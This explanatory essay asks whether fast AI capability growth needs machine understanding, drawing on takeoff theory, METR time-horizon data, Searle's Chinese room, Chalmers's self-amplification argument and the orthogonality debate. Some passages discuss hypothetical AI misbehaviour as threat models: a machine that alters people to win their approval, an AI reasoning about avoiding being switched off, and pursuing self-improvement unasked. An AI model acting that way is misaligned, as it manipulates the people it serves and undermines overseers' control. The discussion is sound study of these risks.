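# Machine understanding and the speed of AI capability growth

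## What is meant by understanding and by fast growth

Since the 1950s, engineers have built machines that do things people once thought only a mind could do, and philosophers have argued over whether such machines understand anything. A newer argument is about how quickly AI systems will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Both arguments bear on whether AI capability can rise rapidly without machines that understand. Capability here means what a system can reliably do, as shown by its performance on tasks.

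Whether rapid growth depends on machine understanding affects how a forecaster should use a curve of past progress. If understanding makes no difference to speed, the forecaster can extend the curve and consider only chips, money and data. If a rapid rise needs understanding and machines lack it, extending the curve will overestimate progress, because the gains it records are of a kind that will run out. If the arrival of understanding would set off a rapid rise, extending the curve will underestimate progress, and a decade of slow growth would be no reason to expect slow growth to continue.

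Imprecise terms make these questions harder to argue about. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two targets sound similar, but the dates are 69 years apart. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training disagree widely even when they use the same data and definitions.

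### Three senses of understanding

Suppose a system is given a written description of a footbridge whose steel deck hangs by vertical rods from two main cables, with 80 metres between the towers. The system has no camera, and this bridge does not appear in its training data. Someone asks which rods will take on extra load if one near the middle snaps. The system correctly replies that the rods on either side of the break will take most of the extra load.

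Whether the system understood the question depends on what "understood" means. Conscious understanding is a state of a mind that means something by its symbols. The philosopher John Searle used the word this way in 1980, when he imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules. In this sense, the system understands only if it has a mind that means something by "cable" and "load". Its correct reply doesn't show whether it has one, because a system with no inner life could print the same words.

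Semantic competence is the ability to use words correctly. In *Lexical Competence* (1997), the philosopher of language Diego Marconi divided it into two abilities. Inferential competence connects words with other words, as in inferring that a suspension bridge has cables, defining "rod", or finding a paraphrase. Referential competence connects words with things, as in naming an object in view or picking out the object a word applies to. Marconi pointed to brain-injured patients who lose much of one ability but keep the other. The footbridge system might explain suspension cables at length but fail to find one in a photograph, while a simple image classifier could label the photograph but do nothing more. Philosophers call the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for grounding, and a system with only inferential competence has, at best, a limited form of it.

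Functional understanding is having an internal model of a subject that supports correct answers in new cases. For the footbridge, something inside the system must correspond to the arrangement of deck, rods and cables and to the way load moves through them. If this model also predicts how a situation changes, it is a world model. We can test for understanding by changing the case, such as by asking what happens if a rod is cut at the end of the span, if two in a row are cut, or if the deck is much stiffer. A system that had only stored a sentence about snapped rods will answer incorrectly when the question departs from that sentence.

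Psychologists' tests of belief show how such checks work. In one standard story, a person finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the reader has to work out that the person expects chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recount how Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in 2023. GPT-3.5, a language model that could pass the original test, often failed to register that the person could now see the popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann also describe later work that traced many of these errors to a missing fact, that people can see through a transparent bag. Many of the errors went away once the experimenters stated this fact. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so its failures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a wrong answer about beliefs may come from a poor grasp of either beliefs or the physical objects in the story.

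These senses of understanding bear differently on how fast capabilities grow. Two systems could perform identically on every task but differ in conscious understanding, so any link between conscious understanding and capability needs a separate argument. Semantic competence and functional understanding are themselves abilities, so they almost certainly matter to capability. The dispute is over how much of each rapid growth requires and whether current methods produce it.

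### What the builders understand

People often move from a claim about a machine, that it understands nothing, to a separate claim about its engineers, that nobody understands intelligence well enough to build such a machine.

The statistician I. J. Good linked understanding to fast growth in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the founding text on the intelligence explosion. He expected both the designers and the machine to need understanding. He wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require people to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He also thought there was little doubt that the machine would need some physical embodiment of meaning as well as of memory.

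The history of the field counts against his requirement on designers. Engineers train current systems by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers in a network, step by step, to reduce its errors. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this procedure works without any human understanding of intelligence, and that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Keller and Eisenmann describe where this leaves engineers, who know the hardware, the matrix multiplications and the training objective in full but still fail to predict many of the abilities that emerge.

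Natural selection produced intelligence without understanding it, which is a good argument that human builders can too. The argument is less useful for predicting how fast they can do it, since natural selection took a very long time. It also leaves open whether the machine itself understands anything. A network that nobody can interpret might contain an excellent model of bridges or a large stock of memorised sentences about them.

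### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument gives a mechanism for this growth but no timetable. The term "intelligence explosion" now covers any accelerating growth in which AI systems improve AI systems.

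Takeoff speed is the timetable: how fast AI capability rises from about human level to far above it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sorted the possibilities by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom also proposed a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, sets out: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into improvement, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In symbols,

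$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

If human researchers supply a constant effort $O$ against a constant difficulty $R$, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If the system instead does the work itself, so that $O = cI$ for some constant $c$, then $dI/dt = (c/R)\,I$, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals of $(\ln 2)R/c$. Self-improvement alone therefore does not guarantee that the doubling time will shorten. For that to happen, either the difficulty has to fall as the system improves or the effort has to grow faster than in proportion to intelligence. Much of the later theory is about how $R$ changes.

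The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a test for slow and fast takeoff that uses economic output in place of intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives his definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. For example, takeoff is slow if annual output rises from 100 to 119, 141, 168 and 200 over four years, then doubles to 400 in the fifth. It is fast if output rises from 100 to 103, 106, 109 and 113, then doubles to 226 in the fifth.

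At 3% growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double, so even the four-year doubling in the "slow" scenario would be an upheaval. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output from prehistory onwards for growth that would count as faster than slow, adjusting the test to the doubling time in each period. It found only two cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Data for those periods are very sparse.

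Bostrom and Christiano define takeoff speeds differently. A four-year rise from human level to far beyond it is moderate by Bostrom's definition and could easily be slow by Christiano's. Economic output can also lag well behind capability if companies withhold a strong system or customers take years to reorganise around it. So two people can expect the same machines on the same dates and still disagree about whether takeoff will be slow.

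### Rate, acceleration and discontinuity

"Fast growth" hides a further ambiguity. The table gives three invented series for some measure of capability, read once a year.

| Pattern | Capability, year by year | Multiplier each year |
|---|---|---|
| High steady rate | 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Accelerating rate | 1, 2, 8, 64, 1,024 | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Discontinuity | 1, 2, 4, 128, 256 | 2, 2, 32, 2 |

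The steady and discontinuous series end at the same value, but the discontinuous series makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in five, then returns to its old pace. The accelerating series overtakes both without such a jump.

Each pattern fits a different view of understanding. If understanding arrives all at once, and little works until it does, we should expect a discontinuity. If systems with better internal models make better AI researchers, we should expect acceleration. A high steady rate is consistent with understanding accumulating in small pieces, or with it never having mattered. Evidence for one pattern is not evidence for another, and people regularly treat a refutation of sudden jumps as a refutation of fast growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI progresses continuously from being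 able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to significantly superhuman systems within another year.

Whether a chart of AI progress appears to curve upwards also depends partly on the scale of its vertical axis. Counted in doublings, the steady series is 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, which plots as a straight line. The two most cited charts use different vertical axes.

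### How fast capability is growing

METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a logistic curve for each model, which gives the probability of success on a task of length $t$:

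$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}.$$

$h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

In January 2026 METR (2026) published estimates from a revised suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time was 196 days when the trend was measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. METR corrected an error in its method in March, so the exact values have since changed. The difference between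 these doubling times still matters a great deal to a forecast, because a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

Models then approached the longest horizons that the task suite could reliably measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements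 above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR published its next attempt, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but performance on work that calls for judgment lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff reportedly found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

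*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. This reanalysis carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the doubling time doesn't change. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, because METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

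A steady doubling time also need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. About three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 fall in that easier range, so counting doublings overstates the progress of those years relative to later progress.

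Reliability also lags. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party reading of METR's data file from October 2026, puts the 50% horizon at about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon rose only from about 49 minutes to 70, and the intervals around both estimates are wide enough that even this gain is uncertain.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and the human times fit a newcomer to the project better than an experienced employee. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's chart therefore greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this some support. It estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of a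 few hours on such work, well short of METR's figures for the best models. But the success rate had been 23% in March, so performance on these messier tasks was rising quickly too.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks instead of using human working times. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from the pattern of results. Epoch fixes the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scores lower, and GPT-4 lower still. Using data to December 2025, Epoch estimates that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Linear growth on this index is compatible with exponential growth on METR's chart, because in METR's formula a constant gain in ability multiplies the horizon by a constant factor. A point on the index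 does not correspond to a number of hours or jobs, or to anything else outside the index, and the index does not capture abilities that benchmarks miss.

The best evidence that AI capability growth is now speeding up comes from internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which METR examined from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On a benchmark index the speed-up was 1.9 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the results from public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal results rule this out. METR cautions that the index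 covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot verify much of the finding.

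## Whether a system without a mind could improve rapidly

METR's time horizons and Epoch's index measure only what AI systems do, so a system without a mind could produce the same results if its outputs were good enough. Many people doubt that a system that understands nothing could get that far, or keep improving if it did. John Searle's Chinese room is the most famous argument in this area, and he later used the same ideas to dismiss warnings about superintelligent machines.

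### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories, such as a visit to a restaurant, and claimed that the programs understood the stories. Searle (1980) tested this kind of claim with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which he imagined doing a program's work himself.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with two batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules, in English, for matching the symbols in one batch with those in the other. He knows no Chinese, but he can follow the rules because they refer only to the shapes of the symbols. People outside pass in more Chinese characters, and he uses the rules to decide which characters to pass back. He doesn't know that the first are questions and the second are correct answers. The people outside conclude that the room contains a Chinese speaker. Searle still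 understands no Chinese, and he argues that a computer running the same program doesn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
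3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands. He did not object to what he called "weak AI", the view that computers can usefully simulate mental abilities. He held that brains are machines that think, but that running a program is not enough to make something think.

The most common reply to Searle was that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant. The philosopher David Cole objected that if running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, that mind is not Searle's, so his ignorance is no evidence against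 it. If someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will express beliefs and memories that come from the program, not from Searle.

Defenders of the "robot reply" concede that the sealed room understands nothing, but argue that a computer with cameras and arms could learn what a hamburger is the way a child does. Others point out that we attribute understanding to each other based on behaviour, and see no reason to treat the room differently.

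Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models have undermined Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. Searle's rulebook converts one string of shapes directly into another. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings, and uses these numbers to produce its answer. Nonzero counts this as an element of understanding, as long as "understanding" doesn't mean the experience of understanding. Searle's 1980 paper never mentions consciousness, according to Nonzero. By 2010, however, Searle was describing its conclusion as one about consciousness and intentionality, the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the original argument does not directly support this change.

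Both sides of the debate over Searle's Chinese room accept that the room gives good answers. Searle had to assume this, because a room that answered badly could not show whether good answers are enough for understanding. His argument therefore does not limit how well the room can perform. Suppose the people outside ask for a better rulebook, and the room responds as well as the best Chinese-speaking computer scientists would. They give the new rulebook to the man inside, and his answers improve, including his design for the next rulebook. Repeating this would produce the intelligence explosion Good described, even though the man would not understand any of the requests or answers.

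But the story is no evidence that such a rulebook could exist, or that anyone could write one without building in a detailed model of whatever the questions are about. The man needs no functional understanding of restaurants or computers, but the rules may contain a great deal of it. The story also doesn't indicate how fast a computer following the rules could answer. If each character took a billion arithmetic steps and the man did one per second, he would need about 32 years per character. A fast computer could do the same steps in a fraction of a second with no more comprehension than he has.

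### Searle on superintelligent machines

In October 2014 The New York Review of Books published "What Your Computer Can't Know", Searle's review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and of a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Bostrom had warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle replied that there was no real danger of machines rising up on their own.

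As The Hedgehog Review (2014) explains, Searle separated features of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, from features that depend on people's attitudes, such as money. He grouped machine computation with money, because it counts as computation only in relation to conscious people. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes him on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Searle thought it did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of the game or of anything else. By the same reasoning, a machine without consciousness has no real beliefs, desires or motives, so it cannot set out on its own to destroy anyone.

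Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, argued against Searle that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not the machine is conscious. He noted that Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, although nobody thinks the cars feel malice towards pedestrians. He expected much greater danger from computers that could run the whole world economy and keep everyone constant company. Such a machine, if it worked to win people's approval, might for example alter them so that they approved of whatever it did.

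The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. It gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when its faulty algorithms made millions of trades in 45 minutes. MIRI also points to two passages, which Searle does not mention, showing that he was attacking a claim Bostrom had not made. In one, Bostrom says that his definition of superintelligence takes no position on consciousness. In the other, he says that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" seems irrelevant to his concerns.

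In a passage that Hibbard quotes, Searle also conceded that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody need care whether a computer that flies aircraft, drives cars and wins at chess is conscious. The same seems to apply to designing chips and writing training code, as Searle's own comparison with the heart suggests. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, so a patient needs a device that duplicates what real hearts do. But the products of AI research are mostly code, designs and measurements, which work equally well whether a mind or a simulation of one produced them, just as a simulated calculation still gives the right sum.

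### Whether improvement needs a will

Searle's position has a better defence than the argument about malice. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, reads him as holding that computers have no will, and so endanger us only as other tools do, when people misuse them. We can apply the same idea to capability growth. To improve a system, someone has to notice a weakness, want to remove it and keep trying after failed attempts. A system that wants nothing will answer questions but otherwise do nothing. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in 1997, after IBM's engineers had improved it.

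On this view AI can still improve, but the people who want it to improve limit how fast it can do so, perhaps severely. If people spend one week deciding what to try for every three weeks of work a system does, even an infinitely fast system would make the whole cycle only four times as fast.

This defence overlooks that the will to improve can come from outside the machine. Searle himself found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. A programmer could also give a machine the purpose of improving AI systems, and AI companies have obvious reasons to do so. The machine would not need to want anything in Searle's sense. It would only need to keep choosing actions that bring it closer to the target, as Deep Blue did in chess. MIRI notes that whether we call winning Deep Blue's "goal" makes no difference to its opponent's chances. A machine's lack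 of will slows improvement only if people let it do the work but don't let it choose which actions to take.

### An explosion of capacities

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a version of the intelligence explosion argument that does not depend on consciousness. He acknowledges that on Searle's view a machine could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind, but he sets this objection aside by stipulating that "intelligence" refers only to behaviour and dispositions to behave. He argues that if machines produce apparently superintelligent outputs, they will transform the world whether or not they are conscious.

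Chalmers then restates the argument without the word "intelligence", since many people deny that it names a single measurable thing. The new version uses two capacities, $G$ and $H$. $G$ could be programming ability, for example. Then $G(x)$ is the programming ability of a system $x$, and $G'(x)$ is the highest programming ability of any system that $x$ can create. Chalmers calls $G$ self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold. First, we can create a system that programs better than we do, so $G'(x) > G(x)$ when $x$ is us. Second, among the systems that follow, multiplying $G$ by some factor always multiplies $G'$ by at least that factor.

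Call ourselves $\text{AI}_0$, and suppose that the best programmer we can build, $\text{AI}_1$, is $\delta$ times as good as we are. The best system that $\text{AI}_1$ can build is then at least $\delta$ times as good as the best that we can build, which was $\text{AI}_1$ itself. Repeating the step gives

$$G(\text{AI}_n) \geq \delta^n\, G(\text{AI}_0).$$

If each generation is 10% better than the last, programming ability ($G$) rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If each is 50% better, it takes 12. $H$ is any ability we care about for its own sake, such as doing science. Chalmers requires only that we can reach any level of $H$ by raising $G$ far enough.

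This argument doesn't assume that the system has a mind, so anyone who rejects it has to say which condition fails. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to self-amplification. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) argues that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on implausible assumptions about growth. This objection is to their estimate of the returns, and it would apply equally to machines with minds.

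A lack of functional understanding, however, could stop the explosion. A system might get better at writing code without getting better at working out what code would make a better system, in which case $G$ would rise without raising $G'$. $H$ might also not rise with $G$, if better programming did little to improve the ability to do science. Chalmers regards the strength of such correlations as an open question.

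Searle's best defence also fits into Chalmers's scheme, as what Chalmers calls a "defeater", which is anything that prevents a system from using a capacity it has, such as a war or a lack of motivation. Chalmers thinks lack of motivation is the most likely defeater, since people or machines might decide not to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He also considers AI that carries out tasks but has no goals of its own, and expects any intelligence explosion involving such systems to be limited. But he doubts this arrangement would last, because he thinks someone will eventually build machines with capacities like ours.

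The formula counts generations, not years. At two years per generation, the 49 generations above would take 98 years. Chalmers gets a faster pace by separately assuming that later systems will run on much faster hardware. He quotes a 1996 calculation by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after two years of work by human-level AI, then after one year, then after six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it.

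### Competence without comprehension

Chalmers's argument allows for mindless improvement. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that nature is full of mindless competence, which he called "competence without comprehension" and discussed at length in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest without knowing the reason, which is that it will then get all the food the foster parents bring. Dennett also compared a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona, which it can closely resemble. Gaudí had plans and could explain them, but no termite has any idea of the finished mound. Dennett saw Alan Turing's work on computers as the same discovery in engineering, since a machine can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

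Searle could accept all of these examples, but he and Dennett disagreed about whether a system that gains enough competences comes to understand. Dennett thought it does, because he held that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of competences working together. Searle thought a program could keep gaining competences forever and understand nothing. Both allow that a mindless system can improve, so their disagreement does not affect that question.

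Dennett's examples give less reason to expect rapid improvement. Natural selection took millions of years to produce mound-building termites, and a colony cannot decide to try a new design next season. Gaudí could find the shape of an arch by hanging weighted strings from a ceiling before anyone laid a stone. This practical comprehension lets a designer discard bad ideas with little effort, which is a reason to think that functional understanding affects speed even if conscious understanding does not.

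### Whether language is beyond mathematics

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that machines will never have general intelligence, because it requires language. A computer can only run mathematical models, they say, and nobody can write an adequate mathematical model of human language use. They regard a conversation as the product of a complex system, one whose parts and rules keep changing and whose behaviour never settles into a stable statistical pattern. Each remark alters what the next one can mean, and the speakers' purposes shift as they talk. They conclude that past conversations are not a representative sample of future ones, so a system trained on them will fail when a conversation goes somewhere new.

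Unlike the Chinese room argument, this argument can be tested against evidence, and a good deal of evidence now counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2022 language models, which learn from past text, could write college-level essays and computer programs and pass entrance exams for graduate study. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that none of this amounts to full mastery of conversation. They may also be right that no model will ever predict what a particular person is about to say, but taking part in a conversation does not require that. A speaker only has to say something suitable, and most remarks have many suitable replies.

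Machines might be able to improve rapidly without ever mastering conversation. Chalmers observes that recursive improvement could in principle start from a system well below human level overall, as long as it was good enough at designing its successors. He adds that it is not obvious that any such system will exist.

### General and instrumental intelligence

The standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity combines two claims. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, so a superintelligent machine might have no goal except making paperclips. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that both claims are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence,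 the ability to find good means to a given goal. The singularity claim requires general intelligence of the human sort, which includes the ability to reconsider the goal.

Müller and Cannon explain the difference in terms of "frames". A chess program looks for the best move and has no information about anything beyond the board. An adult playing chess with a child can step outside the game, decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. To threaten anyone, a chess program would also have to step outside the game, for instance by working out that it needs electricity and more computing power. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to do this could also ask whether winning at chess matters. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who warn about AI suppose that it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns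 it off, but never that it could realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, a distinction Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

Their argument is about danger, but it also applies to the speed of improvement. A purely instrumental system might become superhuman within its frame and then stop, because further progress would need it to see that the problem had changed. A system that could see this could also question the goal of improving itself, and might give it up.

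Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about ethics, but denies that it would usually change its goals as a result, because it would judge any new goal by its current one. A paperclip maximizer that considers preserving ecosystems instead will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, so it will normally keep the one it has. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it comes across unless the maximizer adopts the new goal, and offers it $10^{17}$ paperclips if it complies. The maximizer then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. All of this reasoning is instrumental, and Häggström cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that is not.

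Häggström replies to the AlphaGo+++ example that being able to consider a statement differs from being able to conclude that it is true. An intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will keep it from believing so. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, and the machine will reject that statement too. Häggström admits that his reply fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but he does not rule it out.

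Häggström's reply is more convincing on the question of speed. He agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligent system must be able to take a wide view of its situation, and neither side gives a reason why a machine could not. He also endorses the view that self-improvement is useful for almost any final goal, because a more capable system is more likely to achieve it. If so, a machine with an ordinary goal might pursue improvement without being asked, which is another problem for the idea that machines will improve only as fast as people push them. But the idea of frames does help explain one way progress could stall. A system that keeps designing better networks for passing a fixed test, and never checks whether the test still measures anything useful, will stop making real progress however fast it works.

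### Understanding that changes behaviour

If two AI systems behave identically, down to their speed, but only one understands the symbols it uses, an AI company that asks each to design a successor will get the same design from both. Those successors will have the same time horizon on METR's tasks, and so will the successors they design. If understanding makes no difference to behaviour, it therefore cannot affect how fast AI capability grows. People might restrict work on a system they believed to be conscious, which could slow progress, but the effect would be the same if they were mistaken.

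Perhaps understanding does affect behaviour. MIRI allows that a machine might need humanlike consciousness to match people at planning or modelling other minds, since nobody knows what problem consciousness evolved to solve. Chalmers sees little reason to doubt that engineers could reproduce whatever consciousness contributes to behaviour, though he does not consider the matter settled. If they cannot, machines without understanding will keep failing at some kinds of work. Researchers can then test which kinds these are and whether building better AI depends on them.

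## Learning from text, and the acceleration it was expected to bring

People have written down much of what they know, and a machine that could learn from their books would not have to rediscover it all. But a reader has to understand a good deal already to learn much from a book, so a lack of understanding could hold a machine back. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat therefore predicted that machines would learn slowly until they knew enough to read, and much faster afterwards.

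### Thresholds of knowledge

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because of how much it knows about the task, and only secondarily because of how it reasons. Feigenbaum had seen this in Dendral, a chemistry program whose stored knowledge could narrow 43 million candidate molecules to one.

"On the Thresholds of Knowledge" described three thresholds for any task. Below the "well-formedness" threshold, a system doesn't know enough even to state the problem. Between that threshold and "competence", the level of a typical practitioner, each added piece of knowledge helps more than the one before. Past competence, new knowledge mostly covers rare cases, and past the "total expert" threshold it adds very little. The paper estimated that for many narrow but useful jobs, a system would need 50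 to 1,000 if-then rules to reach competence, and about as many again to get most of the way to expertise.

Performance therefore follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against knowledge. A system that gains knowledge at a steady rate will improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. An observer who sees only the middle of the curve could mistake it for the start of explosive growth.

The programs of the time, known as expert systems, contained detailed knowledge of one narrow subject and failed badly outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that is given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. They also described a milling machine with a hole accidentally drilled through its base plate. Most people would see that it can still cut large parts but that a small part might fall through. A typical factory scheduling program could not draw this conclusion,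 because its builders had never represented the base plate in that much detail. People fall back on a huge stock of general knowledge that everyone shares and hardly anyone states, such as that water flows downhill. Lenat and Feigenbaum called this knowledge "consensus reality".

Reading depends on the same stock of knowledge. In the sentence "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", the grammar leaves open whether the speaker or the statue was flying. To tell, the reader has to know about statues, aeroplanes and the size of cargo. So a system that knows little cannot learn much from text, and it goes on knowing little. Lenat and Feigenbaum said this was why Lenat's earlier discovery programs, AM and Eurisko, had stalled. The only solution they saw was for people to type in the missing knowledge by hand.

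### The crossover and the frontier

Lenat and Feigenbaum drew three curves showing how the speed at which a system can gain knowledge depends on how much it already has. The curve for hand-coding is roughly flat, since a typist works at about the same speed whatever the size of the database. The curve for learning through language starts near zero and rises until it overtakes hand-coding. The curve for learning by discovery, in which the system does its own research, also rises with knowledge but stays below the curve for learning through language for most of the range.

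The curves for hand-coding and reading both drop to zero at a point they labelled $F$, the frontier of what humanity knows. Beyond it nobody can tell the system the next fact, so only discovery is left. If $K$ is the amount the system knows and its builders always use the fastest method, then

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \max\{h(K),\ \ell(K),\ d(K)\}, \qquad h(K) = \ell(K) = 0 \ \text{ for } K > F,$$

where $h$, $\ell$ and $d$ are the rates of hand-coding, learning through language and discovery.

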